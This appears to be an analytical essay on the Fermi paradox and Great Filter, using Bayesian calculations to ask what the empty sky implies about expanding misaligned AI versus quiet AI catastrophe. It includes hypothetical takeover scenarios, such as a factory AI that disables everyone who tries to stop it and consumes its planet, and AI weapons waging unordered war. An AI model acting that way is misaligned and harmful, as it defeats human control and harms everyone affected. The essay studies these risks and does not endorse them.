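# What the silence of the sky implies about how advanced AI might fail

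## The silence, the Great Filter and five ways a civilization's story can end

The silence is the absence of any observed sign of technological civilizations, or their machines, beyond Earth. People have argued about it for decades, usually under the name of the Fermi paradox, because the galaxy looks old enough for a civilization to have crossed it many times. The argument also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that an advanced AI could escape its makers' control, and such an AI might then spread through space. If that had happened often elsewhere, we might expect to see the results, so we may learn something from the silence about which AI failures are likely.

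### What astronomers have looked for, and what they see

The first search, in 1960, used a radio telescope. *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species* (Grimaldi, 2026) reports that more than 200 have followed, none with a confirmed detection. Most looked for artificial radio signals, and a smaller number looked for optical or infrared ones. The most comprehensive programme, Breakthrough Listen, began in 2015 with a ten-year commitment of $100 million. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports about 1.2 million usable pointings since mid-2022 at just one of the programme's instruments, the MeerKAT array in South Africa. The programme's best-known candidate was a narrow radio signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It was the first to pass every check the team then had. The team later found signals of the same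 shape while the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human.

The newest result, from December 1, 2026, is a MeerKAT search of 18 galaxy clusters containing some two trillion stars. None of the signals the astronomers analysed turned out to be alien, according to Portal Vigília's *Cientistas intensificam a busca por tecnoassinaturas alienígenas no Cosmos* (2026). But the search was not very sensitive. The team set its limits for a transmitter with an effective power of 5 × 10²⁸ watts, about 130 times the total output of the Sun (a tightly focused beam could reach that figure in one direction with much less real power). The search would have missed civilizations with radio equipment like ours even if they filled every one of those galaxies. Astronomers have also checked 3I/ATLAS, a comet from another star system, and found no trace of technology, according to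 Mogensen's *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* (2026).

Astronomers have detected no radio signals from other civilizations, but Grimaldi points out that they have searched only a minute fraction of the possible combinations of direction, frequency, strength and other signal properties. Either no signal has crossed Earth in the past 65 years, or some have and we missed them. But Grimaldi calculates that for us to have a high chance of detecting a signal today from within a few hundred light-years, we would have to have missed an implausibly large number, in some cases more than the number of habitable planets in that range. *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures* (2026) describes how the search is getting harder because satellites increasingly produce signals that resemble the ones astronomers are looking for.

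Even without a dedicated search, we can see that space looks untouched. The economist Robin Hanson gave the argument from this observation its modern form in *The Great Filter* (1998). Nobody has taken apart Jupiter or the Sun, or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, although a small colony in the belt could escape notice. Physicists explain nearby stars, our galaxy and other galaxies very well as lifeless matter. Yet settlers who turned a star's asteroids into solar collectors could catch a substantial part of its light, which would make the star look different to us.

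The silence is puzzling because civilizations have had so much time to spread. The Milky Way is about 13 billion years old, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that an advanced species could explore the galactic disk in 50 million to one billion years at speeds far below that of light. A ship traveling at a tenth of light speed would take a million years to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years, so there has been time for 4,500 crossings since the Earth formed. Three quarters of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun, so many civilizations could have started before ours. A single one would be enough if it launched a probe that mined material at each star to build copies of itself.

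The astronomer Michael Hart in 1975 and the physicist Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from models of this kind that we are alone. Vidal and colleagues call the inference flawed, because we have barely searched for probes or for traces of past visits. Their objection seems right about small objects, because a dead machine the size of a suitcase could sit in the asteroid belt indefinitely without our knowing, but it is much less persuasive about large-scale settlement. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in an article also titled *The Great Filter*, argue against critics who say there is no paradox to explain that we would have noticed a wave of colonization by now.

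### The Great Filter

Hanson's essay lists the stages between dead matter and such a wave: the right star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, a civilization like ours, and an explosion of colonization. Each transition has some probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that one star system completes every stage, and multiplying that chance by the number of stars gives the expected number of expanding civilizations. We see none, so the chance for one star system must be tiny, and at least one transition must be much less likely than it looks. Hanson calls whatever makes the chance so small the Great Filter.

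To show how ordinary-looking steps could add up to this, Hanson supposes eleven of them. About nine are biological, one is the right planet around the right star, and the last is a civilization at our stage not destroying itself or permanently banning colonization. If each step has a one in a hundred chance, a biological step has an expected wait of thirty billion years, when only about 0.3 billion are available. The whole path then has a chance of 0.01¹¹, or 10⁻²². Wilman and colleagues compare this with the roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe, among which one would expect about one success.

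The even spread is only an illustration. The silence limits the product of the factors but leaves open which ones are small. Suppose the steps up to our stage were easier than in Hanson's example, and one star in 10¹² got through them. There would then be ten billion human-stage civilizations, meaning those that have reached roughly our present level of technology. For the sky to stay empty, no more than about one in ten billion of them could have gone on to expand. This count covers only our past light cone, the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. An early filter acts before the human stage and a late filter acts after it, and both could exist.

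The timing of events in the history of life on Earth is an unreliable guide to where the filter lies. Wilman and colleagues note that life appeared fairly soon after the planet had liquid water, which could make the origin of life an unlikely candidate. Biologists more often suggest the complex cell, whose oldest known fossils are about 1.78 billion years old. Hanson illustrates the problem with such timings by supposing that you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and that the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. You will almost always fail. In the rare hours when you open all five, the last three locks take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, so the hundred-hour lock looks no harder than the ten-hour one. Earth's history is like one of those successful hours, because on a planet where a step failed there would be nobody to look at the fossils.

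If the filter is early, we are already past it, and the silence is no reason to worry about our future. If it is late, nearly every civilization that reached our stage failed to expand, and we have no obvious reason to think we are the exception. For this reason, Wilman and colleagues recall, the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped in a 2008 article that Mars would prove completely sterile. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, its origin would have to be easy, and more of the filter would have to lie somewhere else, possibly ahead of us. Hanson similarly concludes that finding radio signals from civilizations at our level would be bad news.

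Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in biology. This is a judgement about which steps we understand least, and others could reasonably disagree with it.

### Five outcomes

A late filter stops human-stage civilizations from expanding, but it need not make them extinct. The possible causes would mean very different things for us, so we use five letters to distinguish them. Each letter stands for the fraction of human-stage civilizations that ends in a particular way, so the five add up to one.

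- a is the fraction that expand under their own direction or under that of aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals its makers intended. Picture a people that launches self-copying probes weighing less than a kilogram, which Hanson thought possible within a few centuries. The probes build solar collectors at one star after another, and settlers follow.
- m is the fraction that yield expansionary misaligned AI, which displaces its makers, pursues goals they did not intend and spreads through space. Engineers put an AI in charge of their factories and tell it to produce as much computing hardware as it can. It disables everyone who tries to stop it, uses up the home planet and sends probes to the next star because there is more material there.
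- u is the fraction that suffer a quiet AI failure, a catastrophe caused by AI after which nothing expands. Rival armies hand their weapons to AI systems, and these fight a war that nobody ordered. The makers die. With no one left to run the power stations, the machines stop soon afterwards.
- x is the fraction that a non-AI catastrophe stops. Nuclear war and ecological collapse are Hanson's examples, and either would have to strike before the civilization had settlements elsewhere that could survive without the home planet.
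- h is the fraction that survive without expanding. A world government bans interstellar travel and manages to enforce the ban for good, or a people simply stops growing. Wilman and colleagues cite an estimate that a stable population several times larger than today's could live well on the energy from solar panels covering less than a tenth of Earth's land.

Whether a civilization's story counts as m or u depends on what the AI does once its makers are gone. The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024 that superintelligent AI might end technological civilizations within 100 to 200 years and so explain the silence. Wilman and colleagues answer that an AI able to destroy its makers might not be a threat to itself, and that artificial minds are better suited to long interstellar journeys than living creatures are. If the AI survives and travels, its makers' deaths don't explain the silence.

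The five can also be sorted by what a distant astronomer could hope to see.

| | Something expands: visible from far away | Nothing expands: not visible from far away |
|---|---|---|
| The civilization keeps its future | a | h |
| The civilization loses its future | m | u, x |

With telescopes we can at best distinguish the columns, but for the civilization itself nearly everything depends on the row. A swarm of solar collectors dims its star in the same way whether it belongs to the builders' descendants or to the machine that killed the builders. The silence is therefore direct evidence about the expanding share, s = a + m, but we cannot infer from it alone how s divides between a and m. In the right-hand column, the catastrophes under u and x can be total for the people who suffer them and still leave nothing we could detect, so from Earth they look the same as a contented world that stays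 at home.

"Not visible" here means not visible from far away. A civilization under h might broadcast for millions of years, and a neighbour with a good radio telescope might hear it. But Wilman and colleagues observe that Earth's own signals are hard to pick up at interstellar distances. Earth has also been sending them for only a very short time by astronomical standards.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise beliefs after an observation. It requires a likelihood for each hypothesis: the probability of what we observe if that hypothesis is true. For any two hypotheses,

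odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (likelihood under the first ÷ likelihood under the second).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals one, the observation is no help in choosing between the two hypotheses.

Suppose you walk past a neighbour's house late in the evening and see no light. Before you looked, you thought it 50% likely that he was away, 30% likely that he was at home and awake, and 20% likely that he was at home and asleep. His windows are always dark when he is away or asleep, and dark one time in ten when he is awake. The likelihood ratio between "away" and "awake" is therefore 10, and the odds go from 5:3 to 50:3. The ratio between "away" and "asleep" is 1, so those odds stay at 5:2. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities are about 68% for away, 4% for awake and 27% for asleep. "Asleep" gained seven points because "awake" became less likely,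 although you saw nothing that favoured "asleep" over "away". If a high wall had hidden the windows, you would have seen no light in any of the three cases and would have had no reason to change your estimates.

For the sky, the observation is the silence, and the hypotheses are about how often civilizations meet each of the five ends. The probability of silence under each hypothesis depends on whether we would see an expanding AI and on how many human-stage civilizations there have been. Nobody knows that number, though some philosophers think our existence is evidence that there are many. Given the silence, how should we divide our belief among a, m, u, x and h for a civilization like ours?

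## The argument that expanding AI would be visible

Of the five outcomes, expansionary misaligned AI looks like the easiest to test against the silence, because it should be about as conspicuous as any other settler. The argument that we would have seen it has five premises:

1. Many human-stage civilizations arose in our past light cone, early enough for their machines to have spread by now.
2. A fair share of them built AI that displaced them.
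3. Such AI usually expands.
4. Expansion between the stars is feasible, and we would notice it.
5. We notice nothing.

Given that we see no sign of anyone in the sky, it cannot all be true that many civilizations reached our stage, that a fair share of them lost control to AI, and that those AIs usually expanded in ways we could see. The conflict remains even if "a fair share" and "usually" mean quite small fractions. Suppose a million civilizations reached our stage, one in a hundred lost control to AI, and one in ten of those AIs expanded. There would then be a thousand expanding AIs, and the sky would not look empty if even one of them were visible to us.

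### How the argument arose

Hanson published a version of this argument on November 4, 2010, in "Beware future filters". He credited the point about AI to Katja Grace, who had just finished an undergraduate thesis at the Australian National University on how to reason about the Great Filter. Grace published it herself the next day in "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters".

We can see more than 10²⁰ stars, and none has produced a visible civilization, so the filter must amount to at least twenty factors of ten. If even a tenth of it, or two factors of ten, is still ahead of us, our chance of ever expanding is below 1%. But when Hanson extrapolated from past wars and pandemics, he got low odds that anything would kill everyone. So he wanted to know what large disaster could happen to us that had no smaller precedents.

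Many readers would answer "unfriendly AI", and Hanson replied with Grace's point that "we'd see the paperclips out there". (In a standard example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into them.) For the same reason he ruled out descendants whose values drift away from ours and fast-spreading "grey goo" (runaway self-copying nanomachines). That left slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. All of these seemed unlikely to him. So either the whole filter is behind us, or some danger, whether or not it is on his list, is far greater than it looks.

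Gregory Lewis came to the argument two years later through another post, in which Hanson remarked that the disaster ahead cannot be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible". Lewis wrote *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012) for the forum LessWrong and reposted it in 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. He added that two common worries are in tension. If you are confident that the filter lies ahead, you should worry less about expanding AI, because the many civilizations that the filter stopped evidently did not produce any. If you are confident that expanding AI is the main danger, you should think that most of the filter is behind us, because otherwise we would see other civilizations' AIs. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, calls the two risks anti-correlated, since they can both be small but can't both be large.

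A commenter under Lewis's post wrote that people at the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to AI risk, had always thought that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle of the filter. Another participant looked for anyone who had argued the opposite, that AI would make a good filter and that the silence should therefore raise our estimate of AI risk, but found only refutations. This participant guessed that people connect AI with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of our prospects) and existential risk with the Great Filter, and then assume that AI and the filter must be connected.

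Some people had proposed AI as an explanation. Someone else in the thread pointed to the futurist George Dvorsky and to Wikipedia's list of solutions to the Fermi paradox, which included a badly programmed superintelligence. Nick Bostrom had also listed AI as a candidate in the same 2008 article where he hoped Mars would be sterile.

In August 2014 Stuart Armstrong argued that either the Great Filter is early or AI is hard. An AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must come before anyone builds one. If AI is easy, we may be about to build it, which leaves almost no time for the filter to come between now and then, so it must already be behind us. Progress in AI since 2014 has made it much less plausible that AI is hard.

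### Which premise to give up

Hanson doubts that civilizations are common. In 2010 he still thought that almost all of the filter was probably behind us, though he was not willing to bet our future on it. One participant in the discussion under Lewis's post, who regarded AI as the biggest danger, likewise suspected (and hoped) that some hidden factor makes civilizations rare. If the filter is instead ahead of us and AI is not the explanation, then some other danger, perhaps one that nobody has identified, is much more likely to stop us than AI is, which is uncomfortable for anyone who considers AI the biggest danger.

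Armstrong's "AI is hard" is one way to deny that many civilizations built misaligned AI. Another is to suppose that they died first, but this requires a fatal disaster to arrive before AI nearly every time, and there is no obvious reason why it would. Civilizations would presumably develop technologies in different orders, and some would get to AI before they had the weapon or pathogen that killed the others.

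If most civilizations had solved the problem of aligning AI, that would explain why we see no misaligned AI, but not why the sky is silent. A civilization with a capable and obedient AI is in an excellent position to expand, and would do so just as visibly. If civilizations are common, we have to explain why both a and m are tiny.

Garrett attributes the silence to superintelligent AI, so he has to deny that such AI usually expands. His explanation requires quiet AI failure (u) to be the fate of all but a tiny fraction of civilizations. Suppose that AI killed all ten billion of the human-stage civilizations in the earlier example. If one in a thousand of these AIs went on to expand, there would be ten million expanding AIs. A critic in the 2012 thread had already made the general objection that it is hard to believe all living civilizations would independently refrain from colonizing the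 galaxy, and no easier to believe the same of all robotic ones.

Several commenters suggested that an AI might stay at home because its goal was limited. For example, an AI told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts could stimulate the pleasure centres of every brain, blow up the Sun and switch itself off. Someone replied that an AI that wanted to be as certain as possible of success would also send out probes, in case the explosion had failed or aliens had revived the Sun. More matter and energy help with almost any goal, so an AI has a reason to expand unless it can completely achieve its goal with what it has nearby. It seems plausible that some AIs would have such goals, but much less plausible that practically all of them would.

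Garrett's explanation has another difficulty, which follows from a general point about disasters in Hanson's *Two Types of Future Filters*. Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years. A catastrophe that killed all humans, or even most multicellular life, would probably leave complex cells and sex in place, and Hanson expects that big brains and something as advanced as humans would then evolve again. He therefore counts such a catastrophe as a delay, not a filter. The same would apply to a war between AI systems that killed everyone and then ended. If a planet could produce ten civilizations in succession, each with a 99% chance of ending in a quiet AI failure and a 1% chance of expanding, something would still expand from about one such planet in ten.

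To be a filter, the AI would have to sterilize its planet or stay on guard there. An AI that stayed on guard would resemble a world government that permanently bans interstellar travel, which Hanson thinks might happen because the government fears losing control over colonists. An AI could do the same after getting rid of its makers, but it would have to keep itself running for hundreds of millions of years without ever deciding that it would be safer with a copy at another star.

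The remaining premise is that expansion is feasible and visible. One commenter under Lewis's post suggested that the smallest industrial base able to sustain itself away from a living planet might be too big to fit in a starship. If so, neither living settlers nor machines can spread, and the silence is no evidence about anyone's AI. Another commenter replied that humans had already sent a large piece of metal out of the solar system in the 1970s. This shows that the journey is possible, but such a spacecraft is far simpler than a factory that can copy itself on arrival.

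Civilizations might also hide. A participant in the thread modelled this as a game with 100 players in separate rooms, one of whom is secretly the strongest. Each chooses to expand or to hide. If the strongest player expands, it gets a large prize and everyone else gets nothing. If the strongest player hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing. When all the others are hiding, a player who hides is certain to get the small prize, and a player who expands has a 1% chance of the large one. A cautious player might hide even if the large prize is worth several hundred small ones. But a player who wants as much as possible on average should expand whenever the large prize is worth more than a hundred small ones. The AI in the paperclip example is this kind of player, so the most dangerous AIs would have little reason to hide in this game. An AI that did want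 to hide could not expand much, because anyone who collects the light of whole stars gives off heat that is visible from far away and hard to conceal.

Speed matters more, because an AI that spread at almost the speed of light would reach us soon after the first light from its expansion, leaving us little time to see it coming.

### Three conclusions that people confuse

People have drawn at least three conclusions from this argument: that AI is not the Great Filter, that the risk from AI is low, and that expansionary AI accounts for a smaller share of the risk from AI.

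If misaligned AI usually expands and we would see it expanding, then AI is not the Great Filter, because an AI that visibly expands has passed the filter even though its makers have not. This holds however many civilizations there have been. Even if nine in ten misaligned AIs never left their planets, AI would account for at most one of the twenty or more factors of ten that Hanson counts in the filter.

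It doesn't follow that we are safe from AI, though *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a post on LessWrong, comes close to inferring this. The post argues that, unless we are unique, something must stop civilizations like ours before they grow by another five to seven orders of magnitude, and that whatever stops them is not an AI that consumes resources without limit. It therefore concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the conventional AI scenarios, but many good reasons to worry about the Great Filter.

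The argument's weak point is the condition "unless we are unique". Lewis gives a case in which a planet has one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has one chance in ten of surviving superintelligent AI. With one suitable planet for each of the about 10²² stars in the observable universe, the expected number of civilizations is about 10⁻⁷⁸. We would have no neighbours, so the sky would look empty whether AI killed nine civilizations in ten or none. The silence suggests a low risk from AI only if we also assume that civilizations are common.

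Even knowing that civilizations were common and that we would certainly have seen any expansion would not be enough. We would then set both a and m to about zero and rescale what remained, as with the neighbour's dark windows. Two people could give the same probabilities to u, x and h but disagree about how likely an expanding AI is to be misaligned.

| | a | m | u | x | h | AI catastrophe (m + u) | AI's share of all catastrophes |
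|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, before | 60% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Pessimist, before | 35% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% | 78% |
| Both, after | 0% | 0% | 14% | 29% | 57% | 14% | 33% |

The pessimist's estimate of AI risk falls by more than half, but the optimist's rises from 10% to 14%. The optimist had expected most civilizations to expand successfully, and the silence rules out that outcome as well as expansionary AI. The silence can therefore make someone who starts out fairly relaxed about AI more worried about it.

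AI's share of all catastrophes falls for both of them, as it must whenever we remove m and leave the ratio of u to x unchanged. Lewis claimed only that the silence is substantial evidence for attributing a smaller proportion of existential risk to AI. A commenter under *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of her thesis, was similarly careful and called AI less of a concern relative to other existential risks. A smaller share doesn't mean that AI is less dangerous than we thought, as the optimist's numbers show.

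The remaining conclusion, that a smaller share of AI risk is expansionary, also holds for both people in the table, since all of their AI risk is quiet afterwards. It too depends on civilizations being common, because if we are alone we cannot use the silence to choose between m and u. It also depends on why nothing expands. If Armstrong's "AI is hard" is the explanation, and practically no civilization ever builds a dangerous AI, then quiet failures are as rare as expansionary ones, and the balance between the two could stay the same. It shifts towards quiet failure only if a reasonable number of civilizations build such an AI and nothing expands from them afterwards.

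## How to calculate what silence says

The table above shows an extreme case, in which so many civilizations had failed to expand that the optimist and the pessimist both set a and m to zero. How far anyone should move a and m toward zero depends on how many civilizations have had the chance to expand where we could have seen them do so.

### The probability of an empty sky

Let n be the number of earlier human-stage civilizations that were close enough, and started early enough, for us to see them by now if they expanded. Each expands with probability s and fails to expand with probability 1 − s. If their fates are independent, and if we would notice any expansion, the probability that we see nothing is

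P(silence) = (1 − s)ⁿ.

Suppose one civilization in ten expands. With one civilization in range, we would see an empty sky 90% of the time. With ten in range, the figure is 35%, and with a hundred it is about 0.003%.

If n is zero, the formula gives a probability of 1 for every value of s. We would see nothing no matter how inclined civilizations were to expand, so the silence would be no evidence about s. If n is very large, silence is improbable unless s is tiny. When s is 3/n, the probability of silence is about 5%.

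Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, use the same formula but start counting earlier. Their trials are planets that could support life, perhaps 10²² of them. A planet succeeds if simple life appears on it, a civilization like ours evolves from that life, and the civilization becomes visible across the universe. As with Hanson's list of steps, the silence limits only the product of these three probabilities. Counting from the human stage leaves only the last probability, which is s, but every conclusion about s then depends on how many human-stage civilizations there were.

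Nobody knows that number, and we might also fail to notice an expansion. Suppose that civilizations arise at random and independently of one another. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. Call its mean L, and let d be the probability that we would have detected an expansion if one had happened. Any given civilization both expands and gets noticed with probability ds. To find the overall probability of silence, we take (1 − ds)ⁿ for each possible n, weight it by the Poisson probability of that n, and add up:

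P(silence) = Σ [exp(−L) Lⁿ / n!] (1 − ds)ⁿ = exp(−L) × exp(L(1 − ds)) = exp(−Lds).

The product Lds is the number of expansions we should expect to see. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses the same exponential for the number of civilizations in our galaxy. If the expected number is 100, the probability that there are none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The probability of silence goes to 1 as either L or d goes to zero, whatever the value of s, so silence is uninformative about s if there are no civilizations or we can't detect them. If Ld is large, silence is likely only when s is no bigger than roughly 1/(Ld). Only the product of L and d matters, so twenty civilizations with a 50% chance of detection have the same effect as ten with certain detection. The two formulas nearly agree for small s. With ten civilizations and s = 0.01, the first gives 90.4% and the second,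 with L = 10 and d = 1, gives 90.5%. With s = 0.4, they give 0.6% and 1.8%. The second figure is higher because ten is an average in that formula, so there may have been only four or five civilizations.

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) applies the exponential formula to the whole visible universe, for civilizations that spread from galaxy to galaxy. Suppose that, when civilizations appeared most often, one reached the human stage every billion years in each cube of space a billion light-years on a side. In the paper's model, L is then 1,268 × (1 − v³), where v is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. The v³ term removes the civilizations whose expansion would already have reached us. For the same number of civilizations, L therefore falls from about 1,110 if they expand at half the speed of light to about 38 if they expand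 at 99% of it.

### Why aligned and misaligned expansion look alike

Both formulas contain s, but neither contains a or m on its own. Under one hypothesis, 19% of civilizations expand under their own direction or that of aligned AI, and 1% yield expansionary misaligned AI. Under another, the figures are swapped. With ten civilizations in range, the probability of silence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, under both. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the silence favours neither hypothesis. The same is true of any two hypotheses with the same s.

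The optimist from the earlier table assigned 60% to a and 5% to m, which gives odds of twelve to one in favour of expansion that goes well. If the optimist's opinion about this split does not depend on how common expansion is, then as astronomers keep searching and finding nothing, the probability that anything expands falls but the odds stay at twelve to one.

Some of the first people to discuss the argument treated the two kinds of AI alike. Armstrong's 2014 post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, leaves aside whose goals the AI would pursue, and a commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* wrote that any superintelligent AI, friendly or unfriendly, would spread intelligence through the universe.

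The result requires aligned and misaligned expansion to be equally visible. If they aren't, the likelihood becomes exp(−L(d₁a + d₂m)), where d₁ and d₂ are the chances of detecting aligned and misaligned expansion. For example, if aligned civilizations leave most stars alone, perhaps as nature reserves, while misaligned AIs use everything, d₂ might be twice d₁. The silence would then count twice as strongly against m as against a. Using the silence as evidence about alignment requires a reason like this to think the two would differ in visibility.

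Two hypotheses that differ only in how they divide the non-expanding civilizations among u, x and h also have a likelihood ratio of 1. Olson and Ord define their version of s, which they call q, so that failure to expand can have any cause, from extinction to choosing to give up technology.

### An example with five equal shares

To see how the formula changes beliefs about AI, we need a prior, meaning a set of probabilities from before we take the silence into account. The prior used here is invented for illustration. It treats every way of dividing civilizations among the five outcomes as equally likely. This is the uniform case of the Dirichlet distribution, a family of distributions for shares that add up to one. Each of the five shares averages 0.20 but can vary widely. For example, the prior allows for a universe in which 80% of civilizations stay contentedly at home.

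The first step is to work out what this prior implies about s. If we fix s, the possible ways of splitting it between a and m form a line whose length is proportional to s. The possible ways of splitting the remaining 1 − s among u, x and h form a triangle whose area is proportional to (1 − s)². The probability density of s is therefore proportional to

s(1 − s)².

This is the Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3, the numbers of expanding and non-expanding outcomes, and its mean is 2/5. *Algebraic Bayesian analysis of contingency tables with possibly zero-probability cells* lists the general rule that when Dirichlet shares are added together, their parameters add too. It also lists the rule that the proportions within a group of shares are independent of the group's total.

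Next, we multiply the density by the likelihood of silence, (1 − s)ⁿ, which gives

s(1 − s)²⁺ⁿ.

This is the Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3 + n. Each civilization that failed to expand has simply added one to the second parameter, an instance of the general rule, derived in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017), that updating a Dirichlet prior means adding the observed counts to its parameters. The mean of s is now 2/(5 + n). Because the silence is no evidence about how s divides between a and m, each gets half of it, and u, x and h each get a third of the rest:

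m = 1/(5 + n)  and  u = (3 + n) / (3(5 + n)).

These averages are also the probabilities for the next civilization, if it is like the others. In the table, a always equals m, and x and h always equal u.

| Silent civilizations (n) | m | u | AI catastrophe (m + u) | Expansionary part of AI catastrophe | All catastrophes (m + u + x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.60 |
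| 1 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.389 | 43% | 0.611 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.289 | 0.356 | 19% | 0.644 |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.327 | 0.337 | 3% | 0.663 |

Updating on the silence of a hundred civilizations makes expansionary misaligned AI 21 times less likely, but it lowers the total risk from AI by only about a sixth. Half of the AI risk was expansionary before the update, and almost all of it is quiet afterwards. The silence therefore changes what an AI catastrophe would probably look like much more than it changes how likely one is.

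The total risk from AI changes so little because a rise in u offsets most of the fall in m. As n grows, a and m together fall by 0.40. A third of that probability, about 0.13, shifts to quiet AI failure, offsetting two thirds of the 0.20 drop in m. The total can never fall below a third, and half of its eventual drop occurs within the first five silent civilizations. Going from a hundred civilizations to ten billion would cut m from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion, but would lower the total only from 0.337 to 0.333.

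The total probability of catastrophe rises from 0.60 towards two thirds, because a shrinks along with m, as it did for the optimist. In this example, half of the expanding outcomes are catastrophes for the civilization, compared with two thirds of the non-expanding ones. The probability of staying at home also rises, from 0.20 to 0.327, but not by enough to offset the loss of a.

The table is also relevant to Miller's Bayesian models, in which we know that we face at most one of two dangers, the Great Filter and misaligned AI. That assumption fits an AI that expands but not a quiet AI failure, because a quiet failure contributes to a late filter. In the table, m and u move in opposite directions.

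### How much depends on the starting beliefs

Whether the silence raises or lowers total AI risk depends on the prior. Total AI risk is a weighted average of two fractions: AI catastrophe's share of the expanding outcomes, m/s, and its share of the non-expanding ones, u/(1 − s). The silence moves weight from the first to the second. In the example these fractions are a half and a third, so the total falls. It would rise for anyone who thinks AI catastrophes make up a larger share of the non-expanding outcomes than of the expanding ones.

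The earlier optimist is such a person. The optimist gives expansion 65 percentage points, of which AI catastrophe makes up 5, or 8%, and everything else 35 points, of which it also makes up 5, or 14%. For the pessimist, AI catastrophe makes up 46% of expansion and the same 14% of everything else. If their priors carry as little weight as the uniform prior, ten silent civilizations move the optimist's estimate of AI risk from 10% to about 13%, and the pessimist's from 35% to about 21%. More silent civilizations would bring both estimates closer to 14%.

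"As loosely" refers to the sum of the prior's parameters. The uniform prior's five parameters add up to five, so it carries as much weight as five observed civilizations, one for each outcome. Someone who started from the same averages but with ten times the confidence would need ten times as many silent civilizations to reach each row of the table, so the last row would require a thousand. Someone with a tenth of the confidence would need only ten to reach that row. Very low confidence amounts to thinking that nearly all civilizations meet the same end, whichever it is, so even one or two failures to expand are strong evidence about the rest.

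Not knowing the number of civilizations weakens the update a little. If the number followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten and detection were certain, m would fall to 0.079 instead of 0.067, and the total risk from AI would be 0.360 instead of 0.356.

Verendel and Häggström warn that a uniform prior is only one model assumption among many, although it can look neutral, and that it gives unreasonably little probability to very small values. In the five-share example, the probability that s is below a small number ε is about 6ε². A late filter that stopped all but one in ten billion civilizations would therefore have a prior probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far too low for a hypothesis that serious people defend.

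Verendel and Häggström also try a log-uniform prior cut off at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, under which s is as likely to lie between 10⁻⁵¹ and 10⁻⁵⁰ as between 0.1 and 1. The average value of s is then only about 0.4% before we account for the silence. If we split that evenly, m starts at about 0.2%, so the silence can lower it only slightly. A large fall in m, like the one in the table, is possible only if we start out thinking expansion is fairly likely.

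The prior also keeps the odds among quiet AI failure, non-AI catastrophe and staying at home at one to one to one in every row, because the Dirichlet distribution makes the split among these outcomes independent of s. Statisticians call a share neutral if its size gives no information about the relative sizes of the others. *Modeling partitions of individuals* (2020) cites Connor and Mosimann's 1969 result that all the shares are neutral only if the distribution is a Dirichlet. Someone might instead think that the shares are linked, for example that a universe where hardly anyone expands is more likely to be one where some particular danger kills nearly everyone. For that person, the silence would also change the odds among u, x and h.

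### What the model takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the same five shares apply to every civilization and that we are unsure what they are. Think of an urn with balls of five colours in unknown proportions. Other people have each drawn a ball, and we learn only that nobody drew either of two particular colours. This gives us information about our own draw because we draw from the same urn. If we already knew the proportions, we would learn nothing about our draw from theirs. Someone who was certain that s is 0.4 would think ten silent civilizations a remarkable coincidence, with a probability of 0.6%, and would still expect the next civilization to expand 40% of the time. (In practice such a person would probably start to doubt that there had been ten.)

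The civilizations' fates must also be independent once the shares are fixed. They might not be if, as a comment under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggests, an earlier species' AI controls the region where most species like ours live, and lets them reach our level but forbids them to colonize galaxies. If one such AI stopped a hundred civilizations, they would not be a hundred separate pieces of evidence about how civilizations behave when left alone. If the hundred fell into ten groups, and all the civilizations in each group shared the same fate, the right row of the table would be the one for ten.

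Detection raises a similar problem. The single number d covers failures that happen independently, such as a telescope missing one expansion and catching the next. Sandberg and colleagues treat these separately from systematic failures, in which we would miss every civilization for the same reason. If p is the probability of a systematic failure, the likelihood of silence becomes

p + (1 − p) × (likelihood without such a failure),

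which can never drop below p, however many civilizations there were.

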